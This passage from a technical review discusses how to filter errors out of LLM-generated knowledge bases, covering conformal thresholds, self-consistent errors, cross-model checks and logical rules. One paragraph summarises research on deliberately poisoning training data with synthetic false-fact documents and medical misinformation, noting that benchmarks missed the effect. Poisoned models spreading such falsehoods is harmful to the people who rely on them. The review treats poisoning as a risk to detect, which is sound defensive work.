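Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but temperature scaling does little to separate contradictions from other pairs because it leaves the order of the scores almost unchanged. A filter could get nearly the same flags by moving the threshold. Scores from a large language model can also be very coarse. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found only 10 or 11 distinct values in such models' scores for a set of emails. With so few values, temperature scaling made no practical difference at the low false-alarm rates they wanted, and thresholds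 of 0.96 and 0.99 may produce the same flags.

#### Choosing a threshold on labelled pairs

A more direct approach is to have people label a sample of pairs from the knowledge base itself as contradictory or not. The developers then compute precision and recall at several thresholds and choose the lowest that gives the precision they want.

A random sample is inefficient when contradictions are rare. At the rates in the invented example, 1,000 random pairs would include about 57 contradictions, and the classifier would flag only about 31 pairs at a threshold of 0.99, so its measured precision would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Labelling 300 pairs only from above the threshold would reduce the margin to about 3 points. To estimate recall, the developers would also have to label pairs below the threshold and weight each band of scores by its share of the pool.

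Howard and colleagues do not report a test like this, so the classifier's precision and recall at 0.99 on their statements are unknown. The best test would also have people rate the statements kept at each threshold, because a threshold chosen for its precision on pairs may not produce the most accurate knowledge base.

### A threshold on statements instead of pairs

Howard and colleagues measured such a trade-off for a discriminator, another filter that they applied after the contradiction filter. It works like West and colleagues' critic, scoring each statement separately. They had crowd workers label 10,000 generated statements, trained a RoBERTa model on 80% of them and used the rest for validation. Training took 13 minutes on one graphics card. At three labels per statement and $0.07 per label, the labels would have cost about $2,100 before Amazon's fees.

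They then kept only the top-scoring half or fifth of the GPT-2 XL statements. The last column is the number of statements multiplied by the acceptance rate.

| Statements kept | Number | Acceptance rate | Acceptable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,709,810 | 76.9% | 6.70 million |
| Top half | 4,354,905 | 84.4% | 3.68 million |
| Top fifth | 1,741,962 | 90.1% | 1.57 million |

The acceptance rates come from samples of about 500 statements, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The stricter selections were about as varied as the full collection, but the top fifth contained less than a quarter of the acceptable statements. Workers would have accepted about 69% of the statements even in the discarded bottom half.

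A stricter discriminator discards more statements, which makes the knowledge base smaller and more accurate. A stricter contradiction threshold instead leaves more statements in the knowledge base, possibly making it less accurate.

The discriminator's validation precision of 0.589 and recall of 0.642 are harder to interpret because Howard and colleagues don't say whether they refer to accepted or rejected statements. If they meant accepted statements, the discriminator would probably have been less precise than accepting everything, which would give a precision of around 77%. They more likely meant rejected statements, which make up about 23% of the collection. In that case, the discriminator found nearly two thirds of the bad statements, and about four in ten of those it flagged were good.

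### Thresholds that meet a stated error rate

A threshold that worked on a labelled sample may do worse on new data, partly by chance. Conformal methods account for this chance variation when they use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a stated level. They don't require calibrated scores, but the labelled and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing their statistical properties. Random samples from the same source meet this condition.

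#### Limiting false alarms

The simplest conformal threshold for a contradiction classifier limits the false-alarm rate to *α*. Developers take *n* labelled pairs that are not contradictory and sort their contradiction scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and the filter flags only pairs that score above it. A new pair that is not contradictory is equally likely to rank at any position among the labelled ones, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most *α*.

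A lower limit on the false alarm rate requires more labelled pairs. A limit of 0.3%, the rate in the invented example, requires at least 333. The pairs should also come from different pools, because pairs from the same pool share statements and are not independent.

Bista and colleagues used this kind of limit for email screening with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of 10,000 emails were harmful, there would be 314 fewer false alarms and about 13 more missed harmful emails, and precision would rise from 32% to 69%. The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, so precision would still change if harmful emails became more or less common.

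#### Guaranteeing that a response contains no errors

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, limited the chance that any false claim remains in a response. They had GPT-4 answer a question and split its answer into claims. GPT-4 then wrote five more answers at temperature 1. Each claim gained a point for every new answer that supported it and lost a point for every one that contradicted it.

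The researchers labelled the claims by hand and found a safe threshold for each response, the lowest cutoff at which every remaining claim was true. If the claims scored 5, 4, 3 and 2 and only the one scoring 3 was false, the safe threshold would be just above 3. With 50 labelled responses and a target of 80% error-free responses, the method uses the 41st-lowest of the 50 safe thresholds. The safe threshold for a new response is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions below, between or above those 50, so the chance that the chosen cutoff is high enough is 41/51, or about 80.4%.

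On biographies, the filter raised the share of responses with no false claims from roughly a quarter to about 80%, but it removed about half of the claims. Some responses lost all their claims, such as GPT-4's biography of a Colombian high jumper, which was reduced to a statement of uncertainty about the details.

The guarantee holds on average over possible labelled samples as well as over new questions. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 biographies, questions or mathematics problems in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, and the measured rate varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who sets a threshold from one small labelled sample and keeps using it could therefore be well below the target.

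Averages can also hide large differences between subjects. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applied one threshold to eight subjects, with a target of 80% error-free responses. For Google's Gemma-3 12B, the actual share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. Adjusting the threshold for each prompt reduced the average deviation from the target from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9.

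The adjustment did not preserve much content. For Mistral 7B, another small model, both versions removed about 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four claims per response. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed far less, but it was tested on different models and took its scores from repeated answers instead of token probabilities.

Scoring claims separately can also leave gaps in an argument, because the filter may keep a conclusion after discarding a step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to chains of reasoning by recording which claims depend on which. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this assumes the true dependencies are known, and in practice they may not be. The problem matters less for a knowledge base of independent facts.

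#### Limiting the share of false statements

Most knowledge bases don't need every claim to be true. A user who queries millions of statements cares more about the share that is false. Ordinary confidence thresholds do not generally control that share, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), but several newer methods do.

*IntroConformal* (2026) limits the average share of false claims left in a vision-language model's responses after filtering. One setting guarantees that, on average, at least 83% of the remaining claims are true. A response counts as error-free if the filter removes all of its claims, so the guarantee does not prevent empty output.

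*Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) describes conformal selection, which fits a knowledge base more closely because it chooses items from a large pool. It gives each candidate a p-value, which is low if few labelled bad items scored as well as the candidate did. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-lowest of the *m* p-values is at most *kα*/*m*, and keeps the *k* candidates with the lowest p-values. With *α* = 10%, at most 10% of the selected statements would be false on average.

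#### How much any filter must discard

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that a filter can discard and still meet its target. If *μ* is the error rate before filtering and *α* the highest acceptable rate afterwards, the share is at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

To reduce the false share of a knowledge base from 30% to 10%, a filter must discard at least about 22% of the statements. Discarding 222 false statements from a base of 1,000 would leave 700 true statements and 78 false ones. A filter that also discards true statements has to discard more in total.

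According to the formula, a perfect discriminator could raise the acceptance rate from 76.9% to 90.1% by discarding only about 15% of the statements. Howard and colleagues discarded 80%. A better score could have avoided much of that extra loss at the same acceptance rate, but changing the threshold on the same score could not.

#### When the labelled examples do not match

The guarantees can fail if the labelled examples come from a different model or dataset than the outputs being filtered. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds for the small model Qwen3-4B using claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled for GPT-4. The share of error-free responses fell below the target, especially on mathematics problems and at high targets. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate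 was above the target, and the filtered outputs missed the target in 14.

Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. The filter again missed its target unless the labelled examples included enough falsehoods of the same kind. Including them restored the guarantee but made the threshold so strict that the filter left many more responses empty.

A threshold set on well-known entities may fail on obscure ones, where the model probably makes more errors. Developers could label a separate sample for each type of subject, but they would need new labels whenever they changed the model or the prompt. With Mohri and Hashimoto's method, a few dozen labelled responses per type are enough to set a threshold for the 80% target, but a 99% target needs at least 99 responses.

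## False statements that are never contradicted

If a model gives the same wrong birth date every time, a contradiction filter cannot detect the error because no statement in the pool conflicts with it. A better classifier or a lower threshold would not help.

### How repetition hides an error

Suppose a model gives a particular false answer with probability *p* each time it answers a question. If *n* samples are independent, the chance that they all give that answer is *p*^*n*. The table shows this chance for several values.

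| Chance of the error in one sample | 5 samples | 15 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 33% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 61% |

Five samples nearly always expose an error that the model makes half the time, but they usually miss one that it makes 95% of the time. Taking more samples helps, but if the model makes an error 99% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of getting even one different answer.

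The formula applies to one question at a time, so using an average value of *p* can be misleading. If a model always repeats half of its errors and repeats each of the others with a probability of 50%, the average *p* is 75%. Raising 75% to the fifth power gives an estimate of 24% for the share of errors that would go unnoticed in five samples. The true share is 52%, and it never falls below 50% however many samples the model generates.

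### Claims that no other candidate addresses

In a pool of miscellaneous statements, *n* counts only the candidates that address the same point, which is often just one. Suppose each of the other 26 statements in an average NeuroComparatives pool has a 5% chance of addressing the same property as a given statement. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^26, or 26%. If each has a 2% chance, the figure is 59%. Deduplication and grouping make the pool more varied, which is good for the knowledge base but leaves more of its claims untested.

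A false statement can also go uncontradicted when a relation has many correct values, even if several candidates address the same point. For example, a false statement about one of Kenya's diplomatic partners would not conflict with true statements about the others. Only an explicit denial would contradict it, and a model prompted for facts probably writes few denials.

Vague statements are also hard to contradict. The claim that video chats "generally have higher levels" than text messages is compatible with almost any other statement because it's unclear what the levels measure. Subjective statements are contradicted only if the model also generates the opposite opinion. If opinions in the training text overwhelmingly favor pancakes over French toast, the pool may contain only that view, and the filter will keep it as if it were a fact.

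### A limit on what the filter can achieve

These blind spots put a ceiling on how much any filter that relies only on disagreement can improve a knowledge base. Let *e* be the share of statements that are false and *s* the share of those errors that are stable, meaning that no other output contradicts them. A perfect filter would discard every unstable error and keep every true statement. The stable errors, *es*, would remain alongside the true statements, 1 − *e*, so the error rate would be

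*es* / (1 − *e* + *es*).

If a knowledge base has 1,000 statements, of which 250 are false, and 150 of those errors are stable, the perfect filter would remove the other 100 false statements. Of the 900 statements left, 150 would be false, so the error rate would fall only from 25% to 17%. If just 10% of the errors were stable, it would fall to 3%. When errors are rare, the remaining error rate is close to the original rate times the share of errors that are stable. A knowledge base with 2% errors, 60% of them stable, would end up with about 1.2%.

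Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated such a limit experimentally. They sampled several answers to each question from a language model and used an NLI model to score how strongly each answer entailed every other one. They trained a small neural network on labelled examples to predict from these scores whether the language model's answer was wrong. The network could learn almost any rule for combining the scores, so its performance approximated the best that a consistency check could do. On two question sets and three open models, the best existing formulas performed nearly as well as the network.

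When all the answers agree, the scores look the same whether the shared answer is true or false, so no formula can reliably distinguish the two cases. A better network might still extract a little more information from the scores.

### How common repeated errors are

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model answered a question at temperature 0. If the answer was wrong, the researchers sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if an NLI model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

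Requiring all 16 answers to match is a strict test, but the low temperature makes it easier for a false answer to pass. BERT gave its answer about Mammootty's native language a probability of 82%, which rose to about 98% when the temperature was halved. If a false answer had the same probabilities, 15 samples would all repeat it about 5% of the time at temperature 1 and about 74% of the time at 0.5.

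Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve in this way, a contradiction filter can catch a smaller share of their errors. Suppose a small model answers 40% of questions wrongly and a large one 20%, and each makes self-consistent errors on 10% of questions. A filter that removed every inconsistent error and no correct answers would reduce the error rate among the remaining answers from 40% to 14% for the small model, but only from 20% to 11% for the large one.

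Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one test set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets. The probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

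| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Of the three detectors that needed no training, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary, was the best at detecting inconsistent errors. It was usually the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, often doing worse than guessing. This is largely because self-consistent errors, by definition, have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. If every self-consistent error and a share *q* of the correct answers had an entropy of exactly zero, the AUROC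 would be *q*/2, because ties count as half. At *q* = 90%, it would be 0.45.

The other detectors did not use the sampled answers, so the definition can't explain their lower scores as directly. Self-consistent errors were harder to distinguish from correct answers even with the probes.

Different models seem to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This figure comes from a single pair of models, and it would exclude any questions where Llama-3.1-70B gave the same wrong answer in most samples but didn't meet the strict definition of a self-consistent error.

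#### A looser definition

Darshan and colleagues studied repeated errors under a weaker requirement in *The Detectability Gap* (2026). They used three sets of factual questions and sampled three answers to each question from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted a hallucination when none of the three answers was correct, and called it a "Ghost" if at least two of the three matched. For example, when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times.

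Ghosts made up 16% to 30% of hallucinations for one model, Dream, and 59% to 77% for the other three, depending on the dataset. These shares come from matching answers by their words. When two answers had to entail each other to match, the shares fell to between 7% and 56% across all four models.

If a quarter of a knowledge base were false, the ceiling formula would give error rates of 5% for a share of 16% and 20% for a share of 77%. But these shares are not direct estimates of *s*, because when two of three answers match, the third may still conflict with them. If the matching answers are false, a contradiction filter might detect the error, but a majority vote would choose the false answer.

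Disagreement among the three answers distinguished other hallucinations from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the AUROCs for Ghosts were only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues warn that part of this gap follows from how Ghosts are defined, because they used agreement both to identify Ghosts and to try to detect them. They therefore tried two other measures of variation across whole responses, one based on words and the other on embeddings. With these measures, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained for every model and dataset.

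These measures still used the same three responses. For one model, the researchers generated 18 responses to each of 150 questions, used half of the responses to identify the Ghosts, and scored the other half. The gap remained on two datasets and nearly disappeared on the third, PopQA. Ghosts seem harder to detect, but the original gap overstates the difference.

Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Of the 347 questions on which both models hallucinated, LLaDA's errors were Ghosts on 248. Dream's errors were also Ghosts on only 67 of those 248.

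### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Resampling a single prompt may miss variation that a different prompt would reveal. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions while changing the order of the answer options, the order of the examples in the prompt, or the wording. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when these changes alter individual answers but hardly affect overall accuracy.

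Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Reordering the answer options changed that score by less than half a percentage point on average, but it changed the model's answers to about 60% of the questions.

Some errors persisted when the answer options were reordered. In one question about treating Lyme disease in a pregnant woman, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, wherever it appeared among the options. The version without instruction training also chose tetracycline in the original order but chose other answers when the order changed.

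Most errors on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, stayed the same across prompts, while a much larger share changed on Med-HALT. A contradiction filter that compares answers to several prompts could therefore catch a larger share of errors on obscure medical questions than on common misconceptions.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on answers from three of the benchmarks. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, and between correct and incorrect answers in six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The conclusion is a little too strong, since half of the tests for correctness did find a difference. But the failure on TruthfulQA is expected on a benchmark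 where most errors are stable.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of these studies used small open models. The closest evidence on frontier models comes from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had collected the answers, sampling each question 50 times at temperature 1. One of the two question sets was GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions with four options.

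GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the same entries, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate. In every test, answers with more agreement tended to be correct more often, but the relationship was weak.

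Ding also tested Anthropic's Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because there were so few questions. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers that reached 80% agreement were wrong.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a knowledge base. The questions are much harder than most facts a knowledge base would contain, and a few of the answer keys appear to be wrong. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the lettered options, which statements in a knowledge base don't have. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions tested. Newer models have also replaced both GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7. But the results show that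 high agreement could accompany frequent errors in models much stronger than those in the earlier studies.

#### Errors that several models share

Ding found more overlap between models than Tan and colleagues did. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when about five matches would be expected by chance. This rate is not comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because it leaves out the questions that Sonnet answered correctly and because two models are more likely to choose the same wrong option when there are only three.

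*HalluScore* (2026) also reports substantial overlap between recent models, such as 61.6% for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet and 65.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. This overlap measures how often two models hallucinated on the same questions, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. Different wrong answers would contradict each other, so these figures do not show how many errors a comparison between models would miss.

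A model's overall consistency is also a poor guide to its safety. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how uniformly models applied medical concepts across related prompts. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more likely to make a set of known medical mistakes. But within one model, consistency on a particular concept did not predict where those mistakes occurred, so the finding helps more with choosing a model than with filtering its statements.

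### A signal from the model's gradients

Even when a model repeats an error as consistently as a fact, the two may differ inside the model. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, suggest that a model learns well-supported facts from many different contexts, so small disturbances have little effect on them. They suggest that it learns stubborn errors from a few unreliable examples, so these errors are easier to disrupt even when the model repeats them confidently.

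Their method tests this in three steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second program finds the main name in the answer.
2. The method computes a gradient for that name, which is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter of the model's last block would affect the name's probability.
3. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and computes the gradient again.

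If *g* is the first gradient and *g*′ the second, the score is

S = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′)),

where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the first gradient and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A large gradient that changes direction under noise suggests an error.

Liew and colleagues tested the method with two Llama models and three datasets, on questions where five samples at temperature 1 largely agreed. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage was large on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but only about 0.01 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy did better than in Tan's study, probably because requiring five samples to largely agree is less strict than Tan's requirement that 16 answers have the same meaning.

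The method needs access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare facts, because a model may have learned them from only a few examples too. That is a serious drawback for a knowledge base meant to cover obscure subjects.

### Misconceptions, old facts and planted falsehoods

The causes of self-consistent errors remain uncertain. Tan and colleagues suspect common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later supervised training, but tested neither explanation. Darshan and colleagues found that a subject's popularity did not predict which errors would repeat on PopQA.

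A common misconception is especially hard to find because the people who evaluate a knowledge base may believe it. In NeuroComparatives, for example, such a misconception could pass the filter and also raise the measured acceptance rate, because crowd workers would probably accept it.

Outdated statements can also go uncontradicted. A model trained before an election may generate the previous president's name in every sample. If the training text includes some articles from after the election, the model may generate both names. Most of the text would still predate the election, so most candidates would contain the old name, and the filter could discard the current one.

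People can also plant falsehoods in training text deliberately. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. Models absorbed a false fact more strongly when the documents were consistent and stated it directly. The realism of the documents and the apparent credibility of their sources mattered much less. Follow-up questions may not dislodge such a fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that falsehoods learned in training withstood challenges in conversation better than falsehoods supplied in the prompt.

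*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that inaccurate or outdated online material can bias a model's output even without a deliberate attack.

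The experiment does not show how often a poisoned model would repeat a particular falsehood. If the correct version still appeared in some samples, a contradiction filter could detect the conflict but might then discard the correct version. If the falsehood had completely replaced the correct version, the filter would find no conflict.

Alber and colleagues instead screened the model's responses against a biomedical knowledge graph, a network of established medical relations. The screening caught 91.9% of harmful responses, with a precision of about 80%. It could detect a falsehood even if the model repeated it every time, because the graph did not come from the model.

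### True statements that the filter removes

True answers may also fail to repeat across samples. BERT assigned a probability of only 17% to Florence, the correct birthplace of the composer Conti. If one of five samples from that distribution were Florence, the chance that the other four were too would be less than one in a thousand. At least one other sample would almost certainly contradict the true answer, and false answers could easily outnumber it.

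Ganesh and colleagues' results suggest that such losses could be substantial. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models typically answered 25% to 30% of questions correctly, but they did so consistently across prompts on only 15% to 20%. A filter that kept only consistent answers might lose about a third of the correct ones.

The filter can also discard a true statement because it holds in an unusual context. Water boils at about 93 °C in Mexico City, which is more than 2,000 metres above sea level. If several other candidates give the boiling point of water as 100 °C, a classifier that overlooks the location will label each of them as a contradiction, and the filter will discard the statement about Mexico City. Exceptions and local facts are particularly at risk because a model usually generates the general rule more often.

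These losses raise the error rate above the ceiling derived earlier. If the filter removes every unstable error but also a share *t* of the true statements, the error rate becomes

*es* / [(1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *es*].

If 25% of the statements are false and 60% of those errors are stable, a filter that removes only the unstable errors lowers the error rate to 17%. If it also removes a fifth of the true statements, the error rate falls only to 20%. If it removes 40% of them, the error rate stays at 25%, because the filter has removed the same share of true and false statements. By the rough estimate made earlier, the filter in NeuroComparatives discarded about 38% of the acceptable statements and 58% of the unacceptable ones, so it still improved the collection.

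## Checks that catch errors the model repeats

GPTKB v1.5 is a knowledge base of 100 million triples generated by GPT-4.1. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) checked randomly drawn triples from it by hand until they had 50 they could not verify. The table sorts these by the part at fault to show what kinds of errors a generated knowledge base contains.

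| Part at fault | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 32 | William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district |
| Subject | 9 | "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)", who is obscure and hard to identify |
| Relation | 9 | The television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is its code in the film database IMDb |

The wrong objects were mostly real things related to the subject. McKinley represented Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district. A second model or a reworded question might produce a different name, and a web search could show which name is correct. A logical rule could also catch this error, because McKinley died in 1901 and a current representative has to be alive.

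Subjects that may not exist are harder to check, because a model can write consistent details about a person who never existed. Only outside evidence can show that a person is real, and a failed search is weak evidence that an obscure person doesn't exist.

Most of the doubtful relations probably came from a later step that merged relations with similar names, not from GPT-4.1. Asking GPT-4.1 about the same facts again would not reveal these errors. Having a language model read the finished triples, or restricting the kind of object each relation can take, might catch them.

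Errors were not concentrated among obscure entities. About 75% of triples were true even as the extraction moved further from its starting point and fewer of the entities had a Wikidata entry. Dropping obscure entities would therefore have made the knowledge base smaller without making it much more accurate.

### Asking other models

A pipeline can ask a second model the same question and flag the statement if the answers conflict. This catches a repeated error only if the second model does not share it.

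*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models share errors on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another dataset, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

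Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The two best models may therefore check each other less well than their accuracy suggests. Checking a model with its own reasoning version may not add much independence either. In *HalluScore*, the questions on which Grok 4 and its reasoning version hallucinated overlapped by 66.8%.

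Ding found similar agreement between models from different companies in a much smaller test. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of 12, which could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got six of the 46 questions wrong, though some of the answer keys may have been wrong.

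A model writing a knowledge base can pick any wrong name or date, whereas these tests offered only a few wrong options. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) provides some evidence from open-ended output, namely code in the programming language Rust. Of the non-existent modules (named units of code), 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other hallucinated items. The overlap between models therefore depends on the kind of fact, which may also explain why Tan and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.6% in self-consistent errors on ordinary questions.

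Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions where the first model repeats an error. If it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will contradict 70% of the repeated errors. If that share is 25%, it will contradict about 88%. Both would be a large improvement on a filter that catches none of them, but the second model will also contradict some true statements by mistake.

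### Rewording the question

A model may answer one wording of a question wrongly every time but answer another wording correctly. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) bases a detector on this difference. In its example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not a prime number, but when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

The detector has three steps:

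1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question, and a second prompt removes any that have changed its meaning.
2. The original model answers each rewording.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The score is the share that disagree.

The check has to compare whole pairs because "No, it is not prime" and "Yes, it has other factors" agree even though one begins with "no" and the other with "yes".

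The table gives AUROCs for GPT-3.5. The first column of figures comes from resampling the original question.

| Questions | Same wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Did a US senator from this state attend this college? | 0.56 | >0.99 |
| HotpotQA (open questions) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions (open questions) | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The near-perfect scores are misleading because every number in the first test was prime and the correct answer to every senator question was no. A model that gave one fixed reply to all the rewordings could have scored perfectly without knowing anything about the number or the senator. The gain was about 0.07 on the open questions, which are closer to the contents of a knowledge base.

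Zhang and colleagues also asked a second, smaller model the reworded questions. This raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.88 with one of the two models they tried, but lowered it to 0.73 on Natural Questions. In a version of the senator test that contained only false answers, using a second model caught 21% or 46% of them, depending on the model, while rewording alone caught 97%. The second models refused to answer many of the questions, so they gave no answer that could contradict the false one.

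*SAC3*'s models are old, but its idea is still in use. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used a method called VeriFY to train models to question their own answers. The model answers a question, then writes and answers a related one, such as a rewording, a logical consequence or the same question about another time. It then answers the original question again and declines to reply if its two answers are inconsistent. The training examples contain false answers for the model to catch, so the researchers did not train it to reproduce those passages.

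VeriFY reduced the rate of wrong answers by 10% to 53% across several models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, comparing VeriFY with ordinary self-consistency, which declines to answer when samples disagree.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% | 84% |
| Self-consistency | 58.4% | 2.1% | 39.5% | 97% |
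| VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 15.0% | 88% |

VeriFY is better for a chatbot, which should answer most questions. Self-consistency might be the better choice for a knowledge base built by overgeneration because it leaves far fewer errors.

Rewording a question works best when the model has learned the right fact but a cue in the question brings out a wrong one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports that changing the question's keywords is particularly effective against such errors. A model that has learned the wrong fact may repeat it confidently under every wording. The most direct check for this kind of error is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

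### Logical rules over the whole collection

Rules can expose errors by connecting facts that the model generated separately. A query can find every person with two birthplaces or every child older than a parent, without a classifier or a threshold. Rules need to be written carefully, though, because they can also flag correct facts. Florence and Italy can both be correct birthplaces for the same person, and a person may have had two spouses at different times.

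*BeliefBank* (2021) applies rules of the form "if something is a mammal, it has fur" to a model's stored answers. The researchers had to collect these rules in advance. According to an early draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), a constraint solver reverses answers that clash strongly with others, and a feedback step asks the model again with relevant stored answers in the prompt.

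Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their method, ConCoRD, uses an NLI model to estimate which answers entail or contradict each other, then weighs these relations against the original model's confidence.

#### A three-fact example

ConCoRD looks for the best way to mark every statement as true or false. Each combination of marks gets a score, which is the product of

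- *p*/(1 − *p*) for every statement marked true, where *p* is the model's confidence in it
- 1 − *q* for every relation that the marks violate, where *q* is the NLI model's confidence in that relation

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to Munich being in Bavaria, 40% to it being in Germany and 60% to it being in Austria. The NLI model detects that "in Bavaria" entails "in Germany" (90%) and that "in Germany" contradicts "in Austria" (95%) and, for simplicity, detects no other relations. The factors for the three statements are then 9, 0.67 and 1.5. Violating the first relation contributes a factor of 0.10, and violating the second contributes a factor of 0.05.

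| In Bavaria | In Germany | In Austria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 9 × 0.67 = 6.0 |
| False | False | True | 1.5 |
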